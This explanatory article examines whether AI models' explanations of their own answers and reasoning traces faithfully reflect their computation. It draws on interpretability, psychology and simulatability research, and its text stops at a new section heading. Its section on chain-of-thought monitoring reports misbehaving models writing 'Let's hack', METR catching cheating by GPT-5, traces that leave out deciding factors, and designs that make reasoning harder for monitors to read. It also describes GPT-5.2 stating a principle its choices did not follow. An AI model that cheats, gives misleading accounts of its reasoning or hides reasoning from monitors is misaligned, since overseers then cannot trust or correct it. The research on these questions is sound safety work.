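# How people read AI systems' explanations of themselves, and how accurate those explanations are

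## What it means for an AI system to explain itself

A self-explanation is a statement by an AI system about why it did something, how it works or what it would do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give fluent self-explanations when a user asks why the model recommended a treatment, how it reached a total, what its values are or what it would do in a slightly different case. Researchers disagree about what these statements are worth, partly over the evidence and partly because people want different things from an explanation. A primary-school arithmetic problem illustrates the second reason.

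### One sum, two accounts of it

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1) to make 9. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95.

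The researchers also examined the model's internal activity. A model's individual units tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the team built a second model that is easier to interpret. It approximately reproduces the original's activity using about 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. The team then traced which features influenced which others in producing a given word. For 36 + 59, the trace shows two routes running in parallel.

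One route estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other route works out only the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's reply was partly right, since the network does look up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table, but no step resembles carrying a 1.

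The team traced the 95 inside the conversation and found the same features at work as in the bare sum, which suggests that the model used the same method both times. They also had evidence that these features affect the model's output. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959. This is the same sum, and the answer is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction moved to 1998.

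It is unclear how far one sum generalises. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that they chose to present successes, and that the stand-in captures the original imperfectly. Other models may also add differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used simple statistical probes to read carries directly off the internal activity of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. A model does not always use the information a probe can read, but an explanation that describes carrying might be less wrong for this model. Llama-3.1-8B looks more like Haiku. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes its addition as several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together determine the answer. When *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) surveyed the work, there was still no unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic.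 The Haiku case shows that a model can give a correct answer together with a sensible account of a method it did not use, but it does not show how often that happens.

### The same process writes the answer and the explanation

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs one new token at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through many layers of computation. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and other layers process the information at each position. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

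A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. Most of the model's computation does not appear in the text it writes.

A model generates an explanation of itself through the same loop. When a user types "how did you get that?", the question is added to the text and the model continues from there. It has no separate log of its calculations to consult. Attention layers can carry information forward from earlier positions, so information about the original calculation could in principle reach the explanation, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does. In the case of 36 + 59, apparently no useful information reached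 the explanation.

The model may have described the school method because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, it learned to add and learned to explain adding in different ways. Its training text contains people's explanations of sums, and it learned to produce text like them. Nobody showed it how to add "in its head". Training adjusted the network until it produced right answers, and the two routes are what resulted. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, offers this only as a possible reason, and the tracing does not test it directly, though it fits the reply rather well. When people ask someone "how did you get that?", they often want a justification. Carrying the 1 is a good proof that the total is 95, so the reply fails only if the reader takes it as a report of how the model added.

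### Four kinds of self-explanation

Self-explanations differ in when the model writes them and in what they are about, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The model builds on all the preceding text, so a trace can influence the answer, though not necessarily in the way a reader would expect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which traces did not have to make sense to a human reader to lead to correct answers.

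An *after-the-fact explanation* is a justification that the model writes after it has given the answer. Haiku's reply about carrying is one. It can't have produced the 95, because Haiku wrote it afterward.

A *self-description* is a general statement about the model's character, values or habits, such as that it is careful with figures. A model's predictions of its own behaviour are also self-descriptions. For example, anyone can test a model's prediction that it would answer 105 to 36 + 69 by asking it for the sum.

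Reports of an internal state are harder to check. A model might claim that it is holding a rough estimate of 92, that it is uncertain, or that it feels uneasy. Testing such a claim requires instruments like the ones Anthropic's team used, and for some claims it is unclear what to measure. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) separates the last two kinds. Earlier studies examined whether models can describe patterns in their own outputs, while this one examines whether they can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms. The kinds can overlap. Haiku's reply is an after-the-fact explanation because of when it was given, and taken literally it is also a claim about internal events.

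Users of the leading commercial products rarely see a raw reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary. Anthropic's developer documentation confirms that the thinking text its models display is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A setting controls whether even the summary appears, and Claude Mythos Preview omits it by default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. OpenAI tells developers that its reasoning models use "internal reasoning tokens" before they respond. Its hosted models do not offer the raw text for now, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, but the gpt-oss models, which it released for others to run themselves, do. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also exposes its traces.

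A summary of a model's reasoning trace is one step further from the computation than the trace itself, and it is unlikely to correct a trace that is misleading. When Anthropic made Claude's thinking visible, it cautioned that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss" even in this fuller text.

Anyone who uses a chatbot can get the other kinds of explanation by asking for them. That includes reports of internal states, in the sense that a chatbot will usually give some reply when asked what is going on inside it. Ordinary users have no way to compare that reply with what is actually going on inside the system.

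### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for judging explanations predate today's chatbots. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that researchers had been conflating. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

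Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. The same model gave a more faithful explanation when asked for the square root of 0.64. Its written steps used the square root of 64, and the trace of its internals shows that its computation did too.

As an example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg described a system with an added component that learns to write textual explanations from examples. They argued that plausibility is then the dominant property and nothing guarantees faithfulness. This fairly describes a modern language model explaining a sum, except that the same network now does the sum and writes the explanation.

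In their worst case, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes its explanation to be its actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge bases a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. *Trust* is the reader's belief that the system is right, and *reliance* is acting on its answer. A judge might believe a prediction and still order an independent assessment, or might be in a hurry and set bail by a prediction without believing it much, so a study that measures only trust or only reliance has not measured the other. Palod and colleagues define *appropriate trust* as trusting the correct answers and distrusting the incorrect ones, but a persuasive explanation can raise trust in both.

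Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely, because if they already understood how the model works, they would not need the explanation. Ratings from human readers therefore measure plausibility, however the researchers phrase the question. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to a test that looks more objective, whether people make better decisions with the explanation, because an explanation can be useful without accurately describing how the model works. They imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to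 do with how the system reached its answer.

They also doubted that anyone would find a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it will always disagree with the model on some input, and a determined critic can find that input. They therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or range of inputs but not for another. Measuring the degree is still hard because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly. They use substitutes that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models.

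### Is it right, is it faithful, does it predict?

A reader of a self-explanation might want to know whether the model's answer is right, whether the explanation matches the computation behind the answer, or whether it helps predict what the model will do next. For 36 + 59, a calculator can confirm that the answer is right. To check the explanation against the computation, a research team had to build a stand-in model, and they found that the two match poorly.

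*Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer make these predictions. They use counterfactual questions, which are slightly changed versions of the original. For example, if a model judges two patients for heart disease who differ only in age and reaches different verdicts, age evidently mattered, and a faithful explanation of the first verdict should have mentioned it. An observer sees the first question and answer, then guesses the model's answer to the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it. A score called the normalized simulatability gain measures how much the explanation improves the observer's guesses.

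People will predict that Haiku answers 96 to 37 + 59 whether or not they have read its account of carrying, because they expect it to add correctly. The account misdescribes the computation, but it neither helps nor harms the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Arithmetic fits this assumption poorly, because carrying and the two-route method are different ways of reasoning that give the same answer whenever both are correct.

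The two methods could still produce different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake on 32 + 54, which needs no carrying. A system that joins a poor estimate to a correct last digit could be off by ten on either sum. An observer who believed the system's explanation that it carries would then check the wrong sums for errors. An unfaithful explanation may work well enough on ordinary questions but fail on unusual ones, where a reader most needs it.

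An AI system's explanation of one answer can mislead people about how it will answer a similar question. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". Whether that choice was right can't be settled by calculation, but the explanation can be tested. The stated principle takes no account of who the pedestrians are, so the model should also continue straight if the men and women trade places. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

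## The view that self-explanations are stories, not reports

Perhaps GPT-5.2's stated principle never guided its choice, and the model wrote it because people defend such choices with principles like it. Some researchers think self-explanations in general work this way. On their view, a model writes text in the form of an explanation, which may be sensible or even true, without inspecting how it reached its answer.

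### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the bluntest version. He starts from what "explanation" usually means in research on explainable AI, which is a statement that represents some fact about the mechanism behind an output. He then imagines a model that has produced an output and receives a request to explain it. His argument runs as follows:

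1. Writing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", like writing the answer.
2. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about the first execution, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the activations (the values inside the network as it runs).
3. The model cannot consult those facts when it writes the explanation.
4. The explanation therefore cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise".

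In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change the answer, and perhaps improve it, but the part that looks like an explanation still has no link to the mechanism that produced the answer. He rejects even the word "rationalisation" because it suggests more introspection than he thinks takes place. He describes self-explanations as "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications" and calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

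Sarkar gives the cautionary example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers asked whether the cases existed, not how ChatGPT had arrived at them, but the example still supports Sarkar's practical point that a model's second output has no more authority than its first.

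### Why a reasoning trace may differ from the computation

Sarkar's argument applies best to explanations given after the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and feeds into it, so it is more plausibly part of the process that produces the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the scepticism to traces, but they conclude more moderately that traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability".

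Their main reason is that a language model's architecture lets it work on many things in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer as a memorised fact, recognise the 8 times table and compute the division. A trace that shows long division describes at most one of these routes. One route can also make up for the loss of another. In another of their examples, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12.

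A reasoning trace can even contradict the model's answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, in its sum without noting the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different total from the model's.

The triangle example is stronger evidence than the deleted step because it shows that some of the work happened outside the text. Deleting the step shows only that the model could reach 12 without that step. The model might have had two ways to reach 12 and used the written one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about mechanisms comes mostly from smaller models. They also acknowledge that on hard problems the trace may be part of the computation, in which case researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

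They also set a high bar for faithfulness. The steps must be sound reasoning, the answer must depend on them, and they must include all the relevant causes. Jacovi and Goldberg asked only for accuracy about the process, so a trace that accurately records a reasoning error could pass their test and fail this one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, object to the demand for completeness. They argue that turning a distributed computation into a linear narrative always loses something, and that leaving out a cause is different from misreporting one. In some models, they found, more than half of the traces that fail a test for omitting a planted hint pass other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to calling such traces "unfaithful", but the omission can still matter, for example to a patient whose diagnosis depended on the omitted cause.

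Many researchers take chain-of-thought traces at face value. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought present it as making their systems interpretable, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous vehicles. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o classified the papers, and it agreed with the team's reading on 83% of the 100 papers they checked by hand.

### Mazes solved with the wrong working

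If traces help because they contain good reasoning, training a model on traces with the wrong content should make it perform worse. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step of a trace. They trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. It listed each cell the algorithm considered, with the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance left.

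The researchers trained a second set of models on shuffled traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the trace for a different maze. They trained a third set without traces, then tested all three sets on 1,000 new mazes of the same type.

| Traces in training | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
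| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Irrelevant working helped as much as correct working, and sometimes much more on unfamiliar mazes. In another run, where models learned from a different type of maze, those given shuffled traces in training solved 95.4% of a set of cave-like mazes, against 62.1% for those given correct traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the shuffled share grew, so they suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind current reasoning models, weakened the link between correct answers and valid working. In one case it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

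This is strong evidence against the common inference that if a model answers better after writing a trace, the trace means what readers take it to mean. *Position* (2025) objects for related reasons to calling such text "thinking" at all.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether a model trained on correct traces uses them. In the first row of mazes with traces, correct paths nearly always came with valid working, and the checker was strict, rejecting a whole trace of thousands of tokens for one illegal step. The maze models also never learned English, and commercial chatbots aren't trained by pairing each question with the working for a different one. Valmeekam and colleagues did fine-tune Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, and report largely consistent results, though they warn that its unknown earlier training makes the comparison harder to interpret.

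### People also explain choices they did not make

Psychologists had reached a similar view of people by the 1970s. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly all of them said it had not.

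Choice blindness is a later and more dramatic demonstration. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had.

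Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that when people explain a response, they judge what would plausibly cause it, using theories from their culture, and that this can feel like introspection. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file, varying five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. Women who read the file rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect such ratings.

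The readers' reports matched the observers' guesses closely, with correlations from .77 to .99. On intelligence, where common sense is a good guide, the readers' reports also matched the true effects of the details (.94), but so did the observers' guesses (.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports correlated only weakly or negatively with the true effects (−.31, .14 and .11).

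Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately. Critics later disputed the statistics of the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

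### Does "cannot" follow?

Sarkar's first two premises are sound, but they don't show that an explanation carries no information about the process. The same banking program can make a transfer and then print an accurate receipt if it kept the details. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which Sarkar states as an "if". He supports his conclusion with studies in which models explained themselves badly.

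The premise is partly right, because a model can't read its own parameters or look up its training data. But attention can carry information from the activations in the original calculation forward to the explanation, even if nothing useful seems to have reached it in the addition case.

The premise is even weaker for reasoning traces, because the model works from the text it has already written. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from a trace had little effect on performance, and concludes that the trace mainly stores intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes what a trace's tokens do for the model from what they mean in English. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, but this function need not match their English meaning. That distinction fits both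 this result and the mazes. A trace can therefore contain a lot of information about the process and still mislead someone who reads it as ordinary English.

Lack of access doesn't imply inaccuracy either. The readers of the job file were right about intelligence, probably because common sense was right about it. A model could likewise name the true cause of its answer just by knowing what usually matters in such cases. Sarkar is still right that nothing in the way a model writes an explanation guarantees its accuracy, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence on its own. But this doesn't show that models cannot explain themselves.

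### Invented reasons can still be useful

People invent reasons, but it is still worth asking for them. If a doctor reaches a diagnosis by hunch and then cites the textbook to justify it, her colleagues can check that justification. There seems to be no reason to hold a chatbot's explanations to a higher standard.

Sarkar largely agrees. He notes that human explanations rarely mention the psychological or neural mechanism, and that they serve everyday communication well. Someone who asks a system for a spreadsheet formula needs to understand the formula far more than the model that wrote it. But he objects to the label "explanation". He would have the system first state that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", and then give arguments for and against its answer, to prompt the user's own thinking.

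Barez and colleagues are more worried. They consider a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The explanation helps a doctor verify this diagnosis, but it hides the copying, so the doctor has no warning about patients for whom copying will fail.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) repeat Sarkar's point about access in *From Plausible to Actionable* and recommend that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments, but they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are compatible only if the need for faithfulness depends on what the reader can check. A doctor who can confirm the cited evidence herself doesn't need to know where the argument came from, but its source matters a great deal if she has to rely on the model for that evidence.

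The comparison with humans also makes the models look better than they should in one respect. When people explain themselves by theory, they at least use a theory about people. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 applies a good theory of how schoolchildren add to a network that adds differently.

### What the view predicts

If self-explanations are stories, a model should explain its own answers no better than a well-informed outsider could. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this standard for people, counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation. For a language model, the observer can be another model that sees the same question and answer. If the first model consistently explained its own answers better than the observer did, that would count against the view, as long as the first model wasn't the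 more capable of the two.

If this view is right, explanations should also tend to cite causes that sound reasonable and leave out influential ones that sound silly, just as the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings. Experiments test this prediction directly by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity without changing the visible text. A story based only on the text would stay the same, so if the explanation changes to match what they did, it reflects some information about that internal activity.

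Reasoning traces need a different test, because a trace might be part of the process that produces the answer. The sceptical view predicts that answers will often stay the same when researchers delete or alter the steps. The view would be weaker if answers regularly changed to match the altered steps, especially on problems that the model can't solve without a trace.

One well-controlled experiment in which a model explained itself accurately would refute Sarkar's claim that models cannot explain themselves. It would not refute the claim by Barez and colleagues that traces are frequently unfaithful, which only failure rates across many models and tasks can settle.

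## The view that self-explanations are usable evidence

Most researchers who defend self-explanations accept that they are not transcripts of the model's computation. They argue that the explanations can still be good evidence about the model, but they disagree about why. Some value an explanation that helps an observer predict the model's behavior. Others trust a reasoning trace when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing one. Others care mainly about what people can do with an explanation.

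### Prediction as the standard

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict the model. They compare their approach with older tools for explaining AI systems, such as LIME and SHAP, which fit a simple model that imitates a complicated one on cases close to the one being explained. The simple model is useful if its predictions match the complicated model's, even if it works quite differently inside. Likewise, a self-explanation can help an observer predict a model even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model works inside.

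Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who correctly guesses 70% of the model's answers without the explanation and 80% with it has gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is about 33%. Zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it misled the observer. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%.

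The standard depends on well-chosen questions. Mayne and colleagues cite a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. For most tasks, they therefore took the changed questions from real datasets and allowed at most two details to differ.

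The test is appealing partly because it should keep working as models improve. Researchers who plant a misleading hint learn little when the model ignores it, as newer models increasingly do. But any competent model should change its answer when enough of the relevant facts change, so there is always a change to predict.

An observer may also predict a model's behavior correctly just because the two weigh a case in much the same way. The scoring partly corrects for this, because the observer already uses common sense when guessing without the explanation. But any sensible explanation might still improve the guess, perhaps by drawing the observer's attention to a detail.

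To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The researchers then described an employee with longer service and more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five observers, also AI models, predicted the new answer correctly when they had the model's own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's. Across the study, observers predicted slightly better with the models' own explanations, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to inside knowledge.

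Some of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a new answer whenever the question changed. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, one of the five observers, wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne and colleagues reasonably count this as explanations correcting errors, but an explanation might do that just by making the first answer sound firm. The two observers that made the fewest such errors also gained the least accuracy, about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

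A good score therefore shows that explanations, on average, carry information about behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the stated reasons caused the model's behaviour. It also does not establish the accuracy of any single explanation, such as the one GPT-5.2 gave for its choice in the vehicle dilemma.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A different argument applies only to reasoning traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard tasks a model has to put some of its reasoning into words. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They want automated monitors to read traces and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, so that a developer can block or review the action. Such a monitor can be useful even if traces are incomplete and it misses some cases.

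Their argument starts from the architecture. While a model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only through the text, when the model reads a token it has written. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent steps the model can complete without writing anything. For a longer chain, it has to use the trace as working memory.

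Korbak and colleagues add that people can, by default, understand what the model writes there. They call the two claims together the "externalized reasoning property". They base the second claim on training, because a model that has learned from a vast amount of human text tends to keep using words as people do. The architecture does not guarantee this, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. In the maze experiments, small models without that training on human text gained as much from irrelevant traces as from correct ones.

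Models also write out reasoning that they could do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, and they trust it less because a future model might stop doing it or learn that it is being monitored. They report that the traces of misbehaving models often contain explicit statements of the misbehavior, such as "Let's hack", but it is unclear how much of this comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

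METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) provides some evidence for the argument from necessity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied models that used clues to answer questions they could not feasibly answer otherwise. When a model needed a trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used the clue. A trace can pass this test without being faithful, because it can skip steps or misstate why the clue mattered and still show that the model used it. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR also had an AI review the model's reasoning, and the review detected many cases of cheating.

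Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity "fragile". Developers reward reasoning models largely for correct answers, and enough of this training might make the traces drift from readable English. Rewarding traces for looking good might be worse, because the model could learn to write acceptable text that reflects its decisions less well. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

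New architectures could also weaken the premise that long reasoning must pass through the text. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were alarmed because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

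### When the trace leaves out the deciding factor

Even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer, the trace may omit what decided that answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that relevant reasoning can be missing, and Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found such cases in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records with details such as age, medication and hormone levels, and asked which of ten thyroid conditions the patient had. They then looked at records for which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the trace could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

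To find out which details mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and sampled many new traces. If a model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it does not, at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first group depend on sex. Among the records where removing the detail made a clear difference, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. Another model judged whether they did, and its labels matched the researchers' 95% of the time on a sample of thyroid traces.

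The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry apparently affected the answer mostly by influencing what the model wrote in its trace, even though the trace did not mention them. Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without one of these details and inserted the detail at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

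This result may be compatible with METR's. A model can need a trace to reach a diagnosis without needing to reason at length about the patient's sex, because sex might slightly influence many steps. A complicated clue takes several steps to work out, and those steps are harder to keep out of the text. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to reveal a factor when the model has to work on it for enough consecutive steps. They have not tested this, and computing costs limited them to models with at most 31 billion parameters.

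Defenders of traces can reply that these ones are incomplete rather than false, a distinction Zaman and Srivastava draw. Their experiments also suggest that a trace can carry an influence it doesn't mention. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer and kept the resulting traces. They then gave the models the original question, without the professor's opinion, followed by one of those traces. The professor's answer became more likely even when an automated judge found no mention of the hint in the trace. The judge found only 31% of mentions, however, so some of those traces may have mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only traces without any of the hint's wording, and those findings held.

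The argument from necessity defends the trace as part of the process. It is strongest for the dangers that most concern Korbak and colleagues, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead and avoiding detection, though they leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning. It is much weaker for biases, which may need no reasoning of their own, so it does little to help a doctor who wants to know whether the patient's sex swayed the diagnosis.

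### What people can do with an explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by actionability as well as by plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively.

Suppose a doctor receives a model's diagnosis that a patient has an underactive thyroid, with an explanation that cites tiredness and a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The explanation is plausible if the doctor finds it convincing. The patient might be convinced by much less, and Herrewijnen and colleagues criticize studies of plausibility for tending to ignore the reader's expertise. The explanation is faithful if the tiredness and the TSH level did lead the model to its diagnosis. It is actionable if the doctor can do something with it, such as check the TSH result and order a second test.

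An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. A full record of the model's internal activity would be faithful but useless to the doctor. If the model had relied partly on the patient's sex, as Qwen3-8B did, an explanation that left this out would be unfaithful but might still lead the doctor to the right test.

In their medical example, the model presents the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor decides. They also suggest that models could put technical explanations into plain language for non-experts, or give a group competing arguments before it decides. They propose testing the idea by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations, including their accuracy and speed, but have not yet run the experiment.

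Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the existing tests of faithfulness. Many of these tests compare a model's answers to similar inputs, but a language model may answer differently when it is run again or when a comma is removed. This is a problem for the predictive standard too. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on the same questions and found that random variation accounted for less than half of what the explanations failed to predict, though this does not measure the effect of trivial changes to the input.

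An explanation that people find useful can still mislead them. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that readers often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong. They reply that actionability is "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and recommend a verification step when a model puts a technical explanation into words.

Treating explanations as arguments, as they also advise, does not help the doctor find a factor the model left out, because she has nothing to look up. Asking for the evidence against a diagnosis gives her more to check and is probably good practice anyway, but it won't help if the model omits the same factor there too.

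### Where the two camps part

Both camps accept that self-explanations are sometimes wrong. They disagree about how often, in what way and with what effect on readers. Most of the dispute comes down to questions that experiments can address:

1. Do the stated reasons match what moved the model? Sceptics expect explanations to leave out influences that sound silly or improper. Defenders expect them to include enough of the real ones to be informative.
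2. Does a model know more about itself than an observer can? If it doesn't, its explanation is an outsider's guess, though a good guess may still help someone predict what it will do.
3. Does a model's account of its character and actions match its conduct? A model may have learned to call itself careful from text about careful assistants, without being careful.
4. What do readers conclude about how the system works? An explanation offered as an argument can still do harm if people read it as a transcript.
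5. Do explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones? The case for actionability needs them to, while sceptics worry that a fluent explanation makes any answer more convincing.
6. Does calling the system a machine, a tool or a companion change what people believe about it? If so, the same explanation may persuade people more under one name than under another.
7. How do readers take human terms in the system's own account? Sarkar objects even to the word "explanation", whereas Korbak and colleagues write of models that "think out loud".

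## Do the stated reasons match what moved the model?

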